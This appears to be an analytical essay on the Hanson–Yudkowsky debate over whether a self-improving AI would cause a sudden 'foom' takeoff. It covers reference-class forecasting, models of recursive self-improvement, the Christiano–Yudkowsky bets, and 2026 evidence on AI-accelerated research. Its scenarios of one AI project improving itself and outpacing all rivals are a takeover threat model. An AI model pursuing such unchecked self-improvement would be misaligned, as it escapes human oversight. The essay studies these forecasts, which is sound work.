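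A reader named Russell objected that computers were already helping to design chips, and that as the easy improvements ran out, each generation needed more machine help just to keep the doubling time from growing. In his view, the trend had already continued through a change in its causes, and people who bet against it had usually lost. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know how to resolve this disagreement "in any systematic way", which was awkward because he had recommended arguing about causes on the grounds that such disputes can be resolved. His qualitative conclusion seems to hold against Russell's objection only if the increasing difficulty of chip design does not cancel out a millionfold gain in speed, and he offered no evidence on how fast that difficulty grows.

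In December Yudkowsky made a better argument from the same example, Moore's law. Its history fits a theory in which computing power grows with time alone, one in which it grows with investment, and one in which it grows with the work of researchers who think at a certain speed. All three fit the past but predict different outcomes when the researchers speed up, so the historical record cannot show which to use.

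Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes did not continue. Hanson said it would be only "one or two bits of surprise", meaning he put the chance of this at between a quarter and a half. So he was not treating the series as a law. But he also gave foom less than a 1 percent chance. Together, these estimates imply that he gave foom at most a 2 to 4 percent chance even if the series broke. The growth series cannot justify that figure, since it applies to the cases where the series has failed. The figure has to come from his views on how innovation spreads, which are an inside view of the economy.

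### Which abstractions carry over to AI?

These exchanges reflected a disagreement about what makes a comparison more than superficial. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, posted in June, Yudkowsky likened reasoning from resemblance to the magical belief that pouring water on the ground will bring rain. A computer chip adds because its designer understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would do it, not because the chip resembles an abacus. He allowed that resemblance is a good guide between cases that come from the same "causal-structural generator", but thought it especially unreliable when a forecaster has any motive to prefer one class over another.

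His other example has held up poorly. He wrote that building a neural network and expecting it to think made no more sense than building a computer in the shape of a little person and hoping it would walk. He also wrote that nobody would successfully design AI without being able to explain how the algorithm would produce intelligence. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, and their developers, who understand only parts of how they work, succeeded without the causal understanding he considered necessary. Resemblance to the brain was a better clue than Yudkowsky allowed, though the networks also needed enormous amounts of data and computing power to succeed.

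Hanson complained that Yudkowsky called similarities superficial when he did not know the theory behind them. Yudkowsky answered, under the first post, that "a deep principle times a surface analogy equals a surface analogy". He had in mind the rule of probability that two claims together can't be more likely than either one alone. Suppose a principle of economics is 95 percent likely to hold for human economies, but there is only a 20 percent chance that a machine economy is similar enough for it to apply. An argument that needs both has at most a 20 percent chance of being sound. This is correct, but the rule applies equally when Yudkowsky reasons from evolution and human brains to AI.

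They returned to the subject in November. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson proposed dropping the contrast between surface and depth. An abstraction keeps some details and ignores others, and its value depends on its purpose. A hammer's volume and mass determine how burdensome it is to carry around, but someone judging how it would look on a wall needs its texture and colour, and may be right to compare it with a mask. Hanson claimed that research on innovation and economic growth supplied suitable abstractions for the creation of machine minds, and that humans, farming and industry were relevantly similar in those terms.

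Yudkowsky (2008) asked in *Whence Your Abstractions?* how one finds out which details matter. A thin pin ten feet long has little volume or mass but is very annoying to carry in a toolkit. Anyone who hears this adds shape to the list of relevant properties by imagining packing the pin. On this argument, a causal picture guides the choice of abstraction, so an outside view depends on an inside view to choose its reference class. He also noted that Hanson's examples assess a hammer directly, whereas the growth forecast predicts the behaviour of one thing from that of others. He thought that using one word for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI came very close to assuming the conclusion.

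Hanson answered that he had not made up an arbitrary list of events. He saw Yudkowsky's scenario as a sudden speed-up in growth caused by a stronger feedback loop, and thousands of researchers had spent decades testing ideas about such systems. In December he argued more generally that theories are far too easy to invent, so people should test them on familiar matters, where data is plentiful, before applying them to distant ones.

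The rule is sensible, but it gives Hanson's forecast less support than he suggested. Economists have tested theories of growth on economies run by people, and Yudkowsky asked whether those theories would still hold if the people were replaced. The forecast from growth modes was also Hanson's own, and it rests on a handful of transitions. Yudkowsky asked how many new assumptions one could add to a standard model before it stopped counting as tested, and whether Hanson would be as lenient with a model that favoured foom. Hanson defended the modelling choices in his work on machine labour but did not state a general criterion.

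Yudkowsky's theory did worse when Hanson tried to test it. Yudkowsky held that history speeds up most when an innovation changes the process that produces innovations, as sex changed evolution and science changed human thought. Hanson inferred that the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, and that the later jumps in growth should have come with writing and science. But the three jumps were of similar size, and writing could hardly have caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote helped farmers little. Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought of deriving such predictions, and that growth in numbers is a poor measure of progress in design. Wolves that use 10 percent more energy to hunt 20 percent better may end up fewer, because their prey is limited.

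That may be true, but it leaves Yudkowsky's theory hardly connected to the historical record. Hanson said he hoped Yudkowsky had other data to connect it to. Yudkowsky answered that a rough question needs a less exact fit than a forecast of doubling times. That is reasonable if he is asking only whether progress will speed up.

### Why a change in causes does not establish foom

Yudkowsky's best historical example was the first molecule to copy itself. Nothing like it had appeared in the previous nine billion years or so, and no extrapolation from stars and planets would have predicted living things. He argued that only someone who reasoned about causes could have predicted them, but conceded that he might well have expected the molecule to fill its tidal pool and stop. The example shows that an outside view can miss an enormous change, but not that a weak inside view would have predicted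 it. Yudkowsky could not think of a historical case in which the two methods had disagreed and the weak inside view had been right.

Hanson made a related point in December, when Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI would either stall or explode, with little room in between. Hanson compared this to a start-up that studies many models of demand for its product and finds that nearly all of them predict either failure or billions in profit. The founders then ask for a million dollars, arguing that even a 0.1 percent chance of billions is worth it. Investors are right to be wary, because very few such investments return billions. Yudkowsky answered that Google and Microsoft exist, so no universal law forbids explosive growth. Hanson had not claimed that such a law existed, only that "the mere ability to find models wherein an explosion happens says little" about whether one will.

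Even if one accepts the argument about Moore's law, it shows only that progress would speed up, and Hanson was already forecasting an economy that doubles every week to month. Foom also requires that an AI's improvements outrun the growing difficulty of finding more, and that one project keep the benefits from its rivals. Faster thought does not ensure the second condition, because rivals can buy fast computers too. The change in causes weakens Hanson's inference from the shrinking advantages of past first movers, but removing that argument against foom still left Yudkowsky needing reasons to expect it, and by his own rule those reasons had to be lopsided.

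## What later takeoff debates took from it, and how the forecasts have fared

By 2010 the argument had moved to LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had started in 2009. A user called taw proposed there that people dismiss the singularity without further consideration, because it belonged with "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", which taw said had a success rate of zero. Taw was using an outside view to forecast that nothing would happen, while Hanson had used one to forecast an economy that doubles every week to month.

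Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, called this kind of exchange reference class tennis. He could play too, he wrote, by putting self-improving AI in a class with the origin of life and the arrival of human designers. The lesson of that class would be that people who expect things to go on roughly as before end up looking foolish. He then went through three ways the future might turn out:

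| Outcome | Who expected it | What people would say afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One AI improves itself and overtakes everyone | Yudkowsky | It was like the origin of life |
| The whole economy speeds up | Hanson | It was like the invention of farming |
| Nothing much happens | taw | It was like the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel |

Each outcome would make a different reference class look like the obvious one, but only after the event, too late to help with forecasting. This is a fair objection to treating any single class as settled, but it doesn't make the three classes equally good. taw's class consists of beliefs, so it measures how reliable prophets are and is of little use for estimating how often the world changes. It leaves out farming and industry, which transformed human life without being prophesied.

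### Did Hanson try to end the argument?

Yudkowsky used "conversation halter" to mean a move that tells the other person to stop gathering arguments and implies a penalty for going on. He accepted that stopping is sometimes right. For example, a student might plan to finish three assignments ten, nine and ten days early, but finish them one, one and two days early. If the student then promises to finish the next one eight days early, a friend can predict one day early without hearing why this time is different.

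Hanson's forecast looked weaker to Yudkowsky when he set out its evidence in the same way. He thought the doubling times of brains, hunters, farmers and industry might support a guess about the next doubling time, but not the further claim that listening to other arguments would make the guess worse. The evidence for that claim came from students and their homework, and he saw no reason to apply it to AI.

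One commenter thought this understated the case for outside views, because Philip Tetlock had found that simple statistical models generally beat experts at forecasting political events, which are much less repetitive than homework. Yudkowsky replied that he had not yet read Tetlock's book and would distrust any model built after the events. The commenter had a point, but political forecasting offers many results to check forecasts against, while Hanson had only three jumps in growth.

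Hanson protested that the description was unfair. He had spent more time than most people engaging with Yudkowsky's arguments, had continued long after the June 2008 post, and had never claimed that one projection was all there was to say. He now described inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum. He said that what mattered was how well grounded a forecaster's abstractions were, and suggested that he and Yudkowsky compare the track records of the abstractions each used. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually try to halt conversations, but maintained that he had done so in this post by treating further argument as a sign of pride.

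Hanson was right about his own conduct, because he argued the matter for months, but Yudkowsky was right about the post's closing remark on "excuses".

### From one outside view to many

Three years later Yudkowsky found a precedent for his objection in economics, Hanson's own field. Robert Lucas had argued in 1976 that a statistical pattern can break when people start to rely on it. His example was the Phillips curve, a trade-off between inflation and unemployment that economists had observed while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect the higher inflation, and the curve shifted. Lucas concluded that economists should model the preferences, technology and constraints behind such a pattern, because these are more likely to stay the same when policy changes.

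Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, applied this to Moore's law with a deliberately crude calculation. Suppose human researchers double the speed of chips every 18 months. If the researchers themselves ran on those chips, the first doubling would take 18 months, the second nine, the third four and a half, and speed would become infinite after 36 months. He didn't believe the figure, but he thought progress would accelerate in such a case. Chips might become harder to improve, but he argued that any regular rise in difficulty steep enough to prevent the acceleration would also have stopped human engineers from keeping up exponential progress, which they did.

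That argument works only if the amount of human research stayed constant. Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, mentions research suggesting that science usually needs exponentially more researchers to keep making discoveries at a constant rate. To see why this matters, let chip speed V depend on accumulated research S:

V = S^p

If the industry keeps hiring, so that S grows exponentially, V also grows exponentially for any positive p. The historical trend therefore looks the same whether improvements are getting harder quickly or slowly. Now fix the number of researchers and run them on the chips, so that research accumulates in proportion to V:

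dS/dt = S^p

Speed becomes infinite in a finite time if p is above 1, grows exponentially if p equals 1, and grows more slowly if p is below 1. For chips, p is probably above 1, because the number of engineers can't have grown nearly as fast as the number of transistors. But learning this requires measuring research effort, which the trend line leaves out. The equation also ignores the time that factories and experiments take.

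Yudkowsky also objected to Hanson's model of an economy of emulated human brains. The model allowed for more minds but not for faster, larger or better-designed ones, and he expected each of these improvements to matter more than the number of minds. He thought these omissions would all lead the model to underestimate growth. Hanson answered, in a comment on a draft, that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean thinking it negligible, and that useful models nearly always leave out something important. Yudkowsky's objection doesn't affect the figure of a week to a month, which Hanson took from the growth record rather than the emulation model.

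Yudkowsky admitted that complicated causal models are hard to fit to limited data. He also complained that Hanson's estimate was more precise than anyone's knowledge allowed, then observed that "I don't know, so you can't know either" is a suspicious kind of argument.

In July 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, suggested a compromise in which forecasters take several reference classes, weight each by its relevance, and then adjust the result for anything known about the particular case. He compared this to choosing a restaurant by combining online reviews, a friend's opinion and one's own liking for Asian food. Diners who have just eaten a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet should adjust for that, because reviews can't predict how the meal will taste to them. He also recommended saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others.

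A reader asked whether choosing and weighting the reference classes was itself an inside view. Another replied that a forecaster could fix the method before looking at the problem, as one might decide in advance how to pick ten experts. That would prevent some cheating, but it would not have helped Hanson and Yudkowsky much, because they already knew what each class implied about AI.

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, listed the things he had heard people call an outside view, including extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting anything that sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He worried that people trusted these other methods because reference classes had done well in experiments, and he advised them to drop the term and name the method they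 were using. Kahneman and Lovallo had counted extending a trend as part of the inside view, so the meaning had partly reversed.

Yudkowsky predicted that people would keep the same habits and relabel them "reference class forecasting". He proposed a test in which a forecaster is drawing an analogy if the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from each other. Hanson's growth forecast is hard to classify by this test, since animal brains, hunting bands and factories already differ enormously from each other.

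### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The dispute resumed in late 2021, when Yudkowsky debated Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who had defended smooth growth curves against Garfinkel. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy gradually enough for people to see it coming. He made the testable prediction that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

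His reason was that people can nearly always build a slightly worse version of a new technology slightly earlier, so an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that "before" might mean a month, or even an hour. A tiny change in design can produce a huge change in results. In a nuclear pile, for example, neutrons die out if each one produces 0.999 successors on average, but multiply without limit if each produces 1.001.

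Alexander says Christiano took over the gradualist side from Hanson, but their positions differ. Hanson expected emulated brains and a sharp switch between growth modes, with little warning. Christiano expected machine learning and a continuous acceleration, though he still gave a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance, while Hanson gave foom less than 1 percent. Hanson's transition might also fail Christiano's test, which requires output to double over four years before it first doubles in one. Hanson had written that the economy could be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable change. If output grew by 5, 5, 15 and 40 percent in the four years before its first annual doubling, it would have risen by only 78 percent, short of the required doubling.

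Christiano and Yudkowsky both relied on reference classes. Christiano cited ships, computers and chess programs, which had improved steadily, and Yudkowsky cited the first aeroplane, the atomic bomb and the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano had a good reply to the chimpanzee example. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a large improvement could go unused for a long time, whereas companies select AI for usefulness and would adopt such an improvement as soon as they found it.

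In the transcript by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky (2021), Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked what the history of innovation could show about one particular invention. He argued that an undiscovered algorithm that can do science as well as people without enormous computing power either exists or doesn't, whatever the usual size of past innovations. He is right, but nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists, so forecasters still need some basis for estimating the probability.

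They also disagreed about what a smooth trend shows. Matthew Barnett, a commenter, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had roughly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could have predicted from that trend which abilities would appear when. An AI might improve by the same amount every year and still become dangerous within a single year. Christiano said he was willing to forecast revenue, jobs or any other measure Yudkowsky preferred.

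### One bet on mathematics

Christiano and Yudkowsky had difficulty finding a prediction on which they differed, because Yudkowsky also expected fairly ordinary progress until shortly before the end. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Christiano gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

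In July 2025, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind's system had reached that standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI reported the same result for its own system. Willison (2025) notes on *Simon Willison's Weblog* that both systems scored 35 out of 42 points, solving the first five problems and missing the sixth, which is meant to be the hardest.

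Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who trusted their judgement equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky's by two to one. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved only to about 1.1 to one in Christiano's favour. Both men had thought about the question for a few hours at most, and both put the chance well below half.

Christiano had written in advance that the bet mainly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, and companies had invested little in it, so he thought a surprise there would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth where investment is heavy. He still expected a gold medal to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to about 50 percent, which seems a large change for a result that he thought had so little bearing on the theory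 behind the disagreement.

### The forecasts of 2008 in December 2026

Hanson's growth forecast has not yet been tested. His range of dates for the next transition runs well into this century and beyond, so the fact that the transition hasn't happened yet counts only slightly against him. According to Alexander, world output was doubling about every 25 years in 2022, or growing a little under 3 percent a year. That is a bigger problem for Hanson's preferred model, in which the economy was still speeding up towards a doubling time of 6.3 years. De Long's allowance for better goods may explain part of the difference, but 25 years is slower even than the 15-year doubling time from which Hanson started.

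Neither man foresaw that large neural networks would come first. In September 2021 Yudkowsky acknowledged that deep learning, the method of training them, had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson. He took this to mean that reality could be more extreme than the scenarios he defended. He may be right, but this progress was not much like foom, because the networks improved over many years as companies made them larger in full view of their competitors.

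Hanson did worse on timing. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps several. He saw the boom of the 2010s as much like earlier ones, in which people had also taken impressive demonstrations as signs that success was near. He also argued that innovation is not very "lumpy", meaning that it comes mostly in small steps. His evidence was that no single advance accounts for much of the total in academic citations or in the gradual improvement of locomotives. If AI could arrive in one leap at any time, with an average wait of two centuries, the chance would be half a percent every year, but the chance in the next few years is far lower if AI needs a great many small advances and most of them are still to come.

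Hanson seems to have been roughly right that progress would come in small steps, but badly wrong about how many remained. His estimate also differed by a century or more from his own growth forecast, which was also an outside view. In that forecast he had called the next transition "perhaps overdue", and he thought human-level machines would most likely cause it.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, discusses an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and concludes that AI labour has roughly doubled the speed of AI research without a shortage of computing power for experiments. He now expects AI to automate this research fully sooner than he did before. He also thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely but "far from inevitable", because a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. In a revised version, Davidson added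 the condition that one takes METR's report at face value.

A twofold speed-up fits Christiano's view that mediocre self-improvement comes first, and this stage has already lasted longer than the hour Yudkowsky allowed for. The speed-up is weaker evidence about Hanson's view, because he also expected machines to speed up research.

One of the main trends may also have sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models released since 2022. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, in this case OpenAI's own code, after the first stage of its training. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Yudkowsky had argued that such trends would speed up once machines did the research, so this looks at first like the event he described.

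The cause is disputed, however. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. On this account, the old trend was unusually slow and AI did not cause the break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indices of AI capability show no matching break, and METR suggests this is because models differ in how well they use longer output. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that the measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

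As with Moore's law, the curve of Anthropic's progress doesn't by itself show why that progress sped up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic's speedup may be the same gain arriving later, with little help from AI systems doing research.

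The record favours Hanson most on competition. He expected know-how to leak between rivals, and Epoch AI (2026), a research group, finds that since January 2026 the best models with freely downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. *How far behind are open models?* gives a larger gap, of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six on public ones, which suggests that public tests make open models look better than they are. These comparisons all leave out the leading companies' unreleased systems.

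A lead of a few months is small while progress takes years, but it would be large in the future either man predicted. A four-month lead would equal four doublings if output doubled every month, or about 17 if it doubled every week. Hanson had assumed that a lead lasts some fraction of a doubling time, so rivals would catch up faster as growth sped up. Yudkowsky expected the leader to pull away once its AI was doing the research. Nobody has yet seen an AI improve itself without substantial human help, so the gap measured in 2026 cannot show which of them is right.
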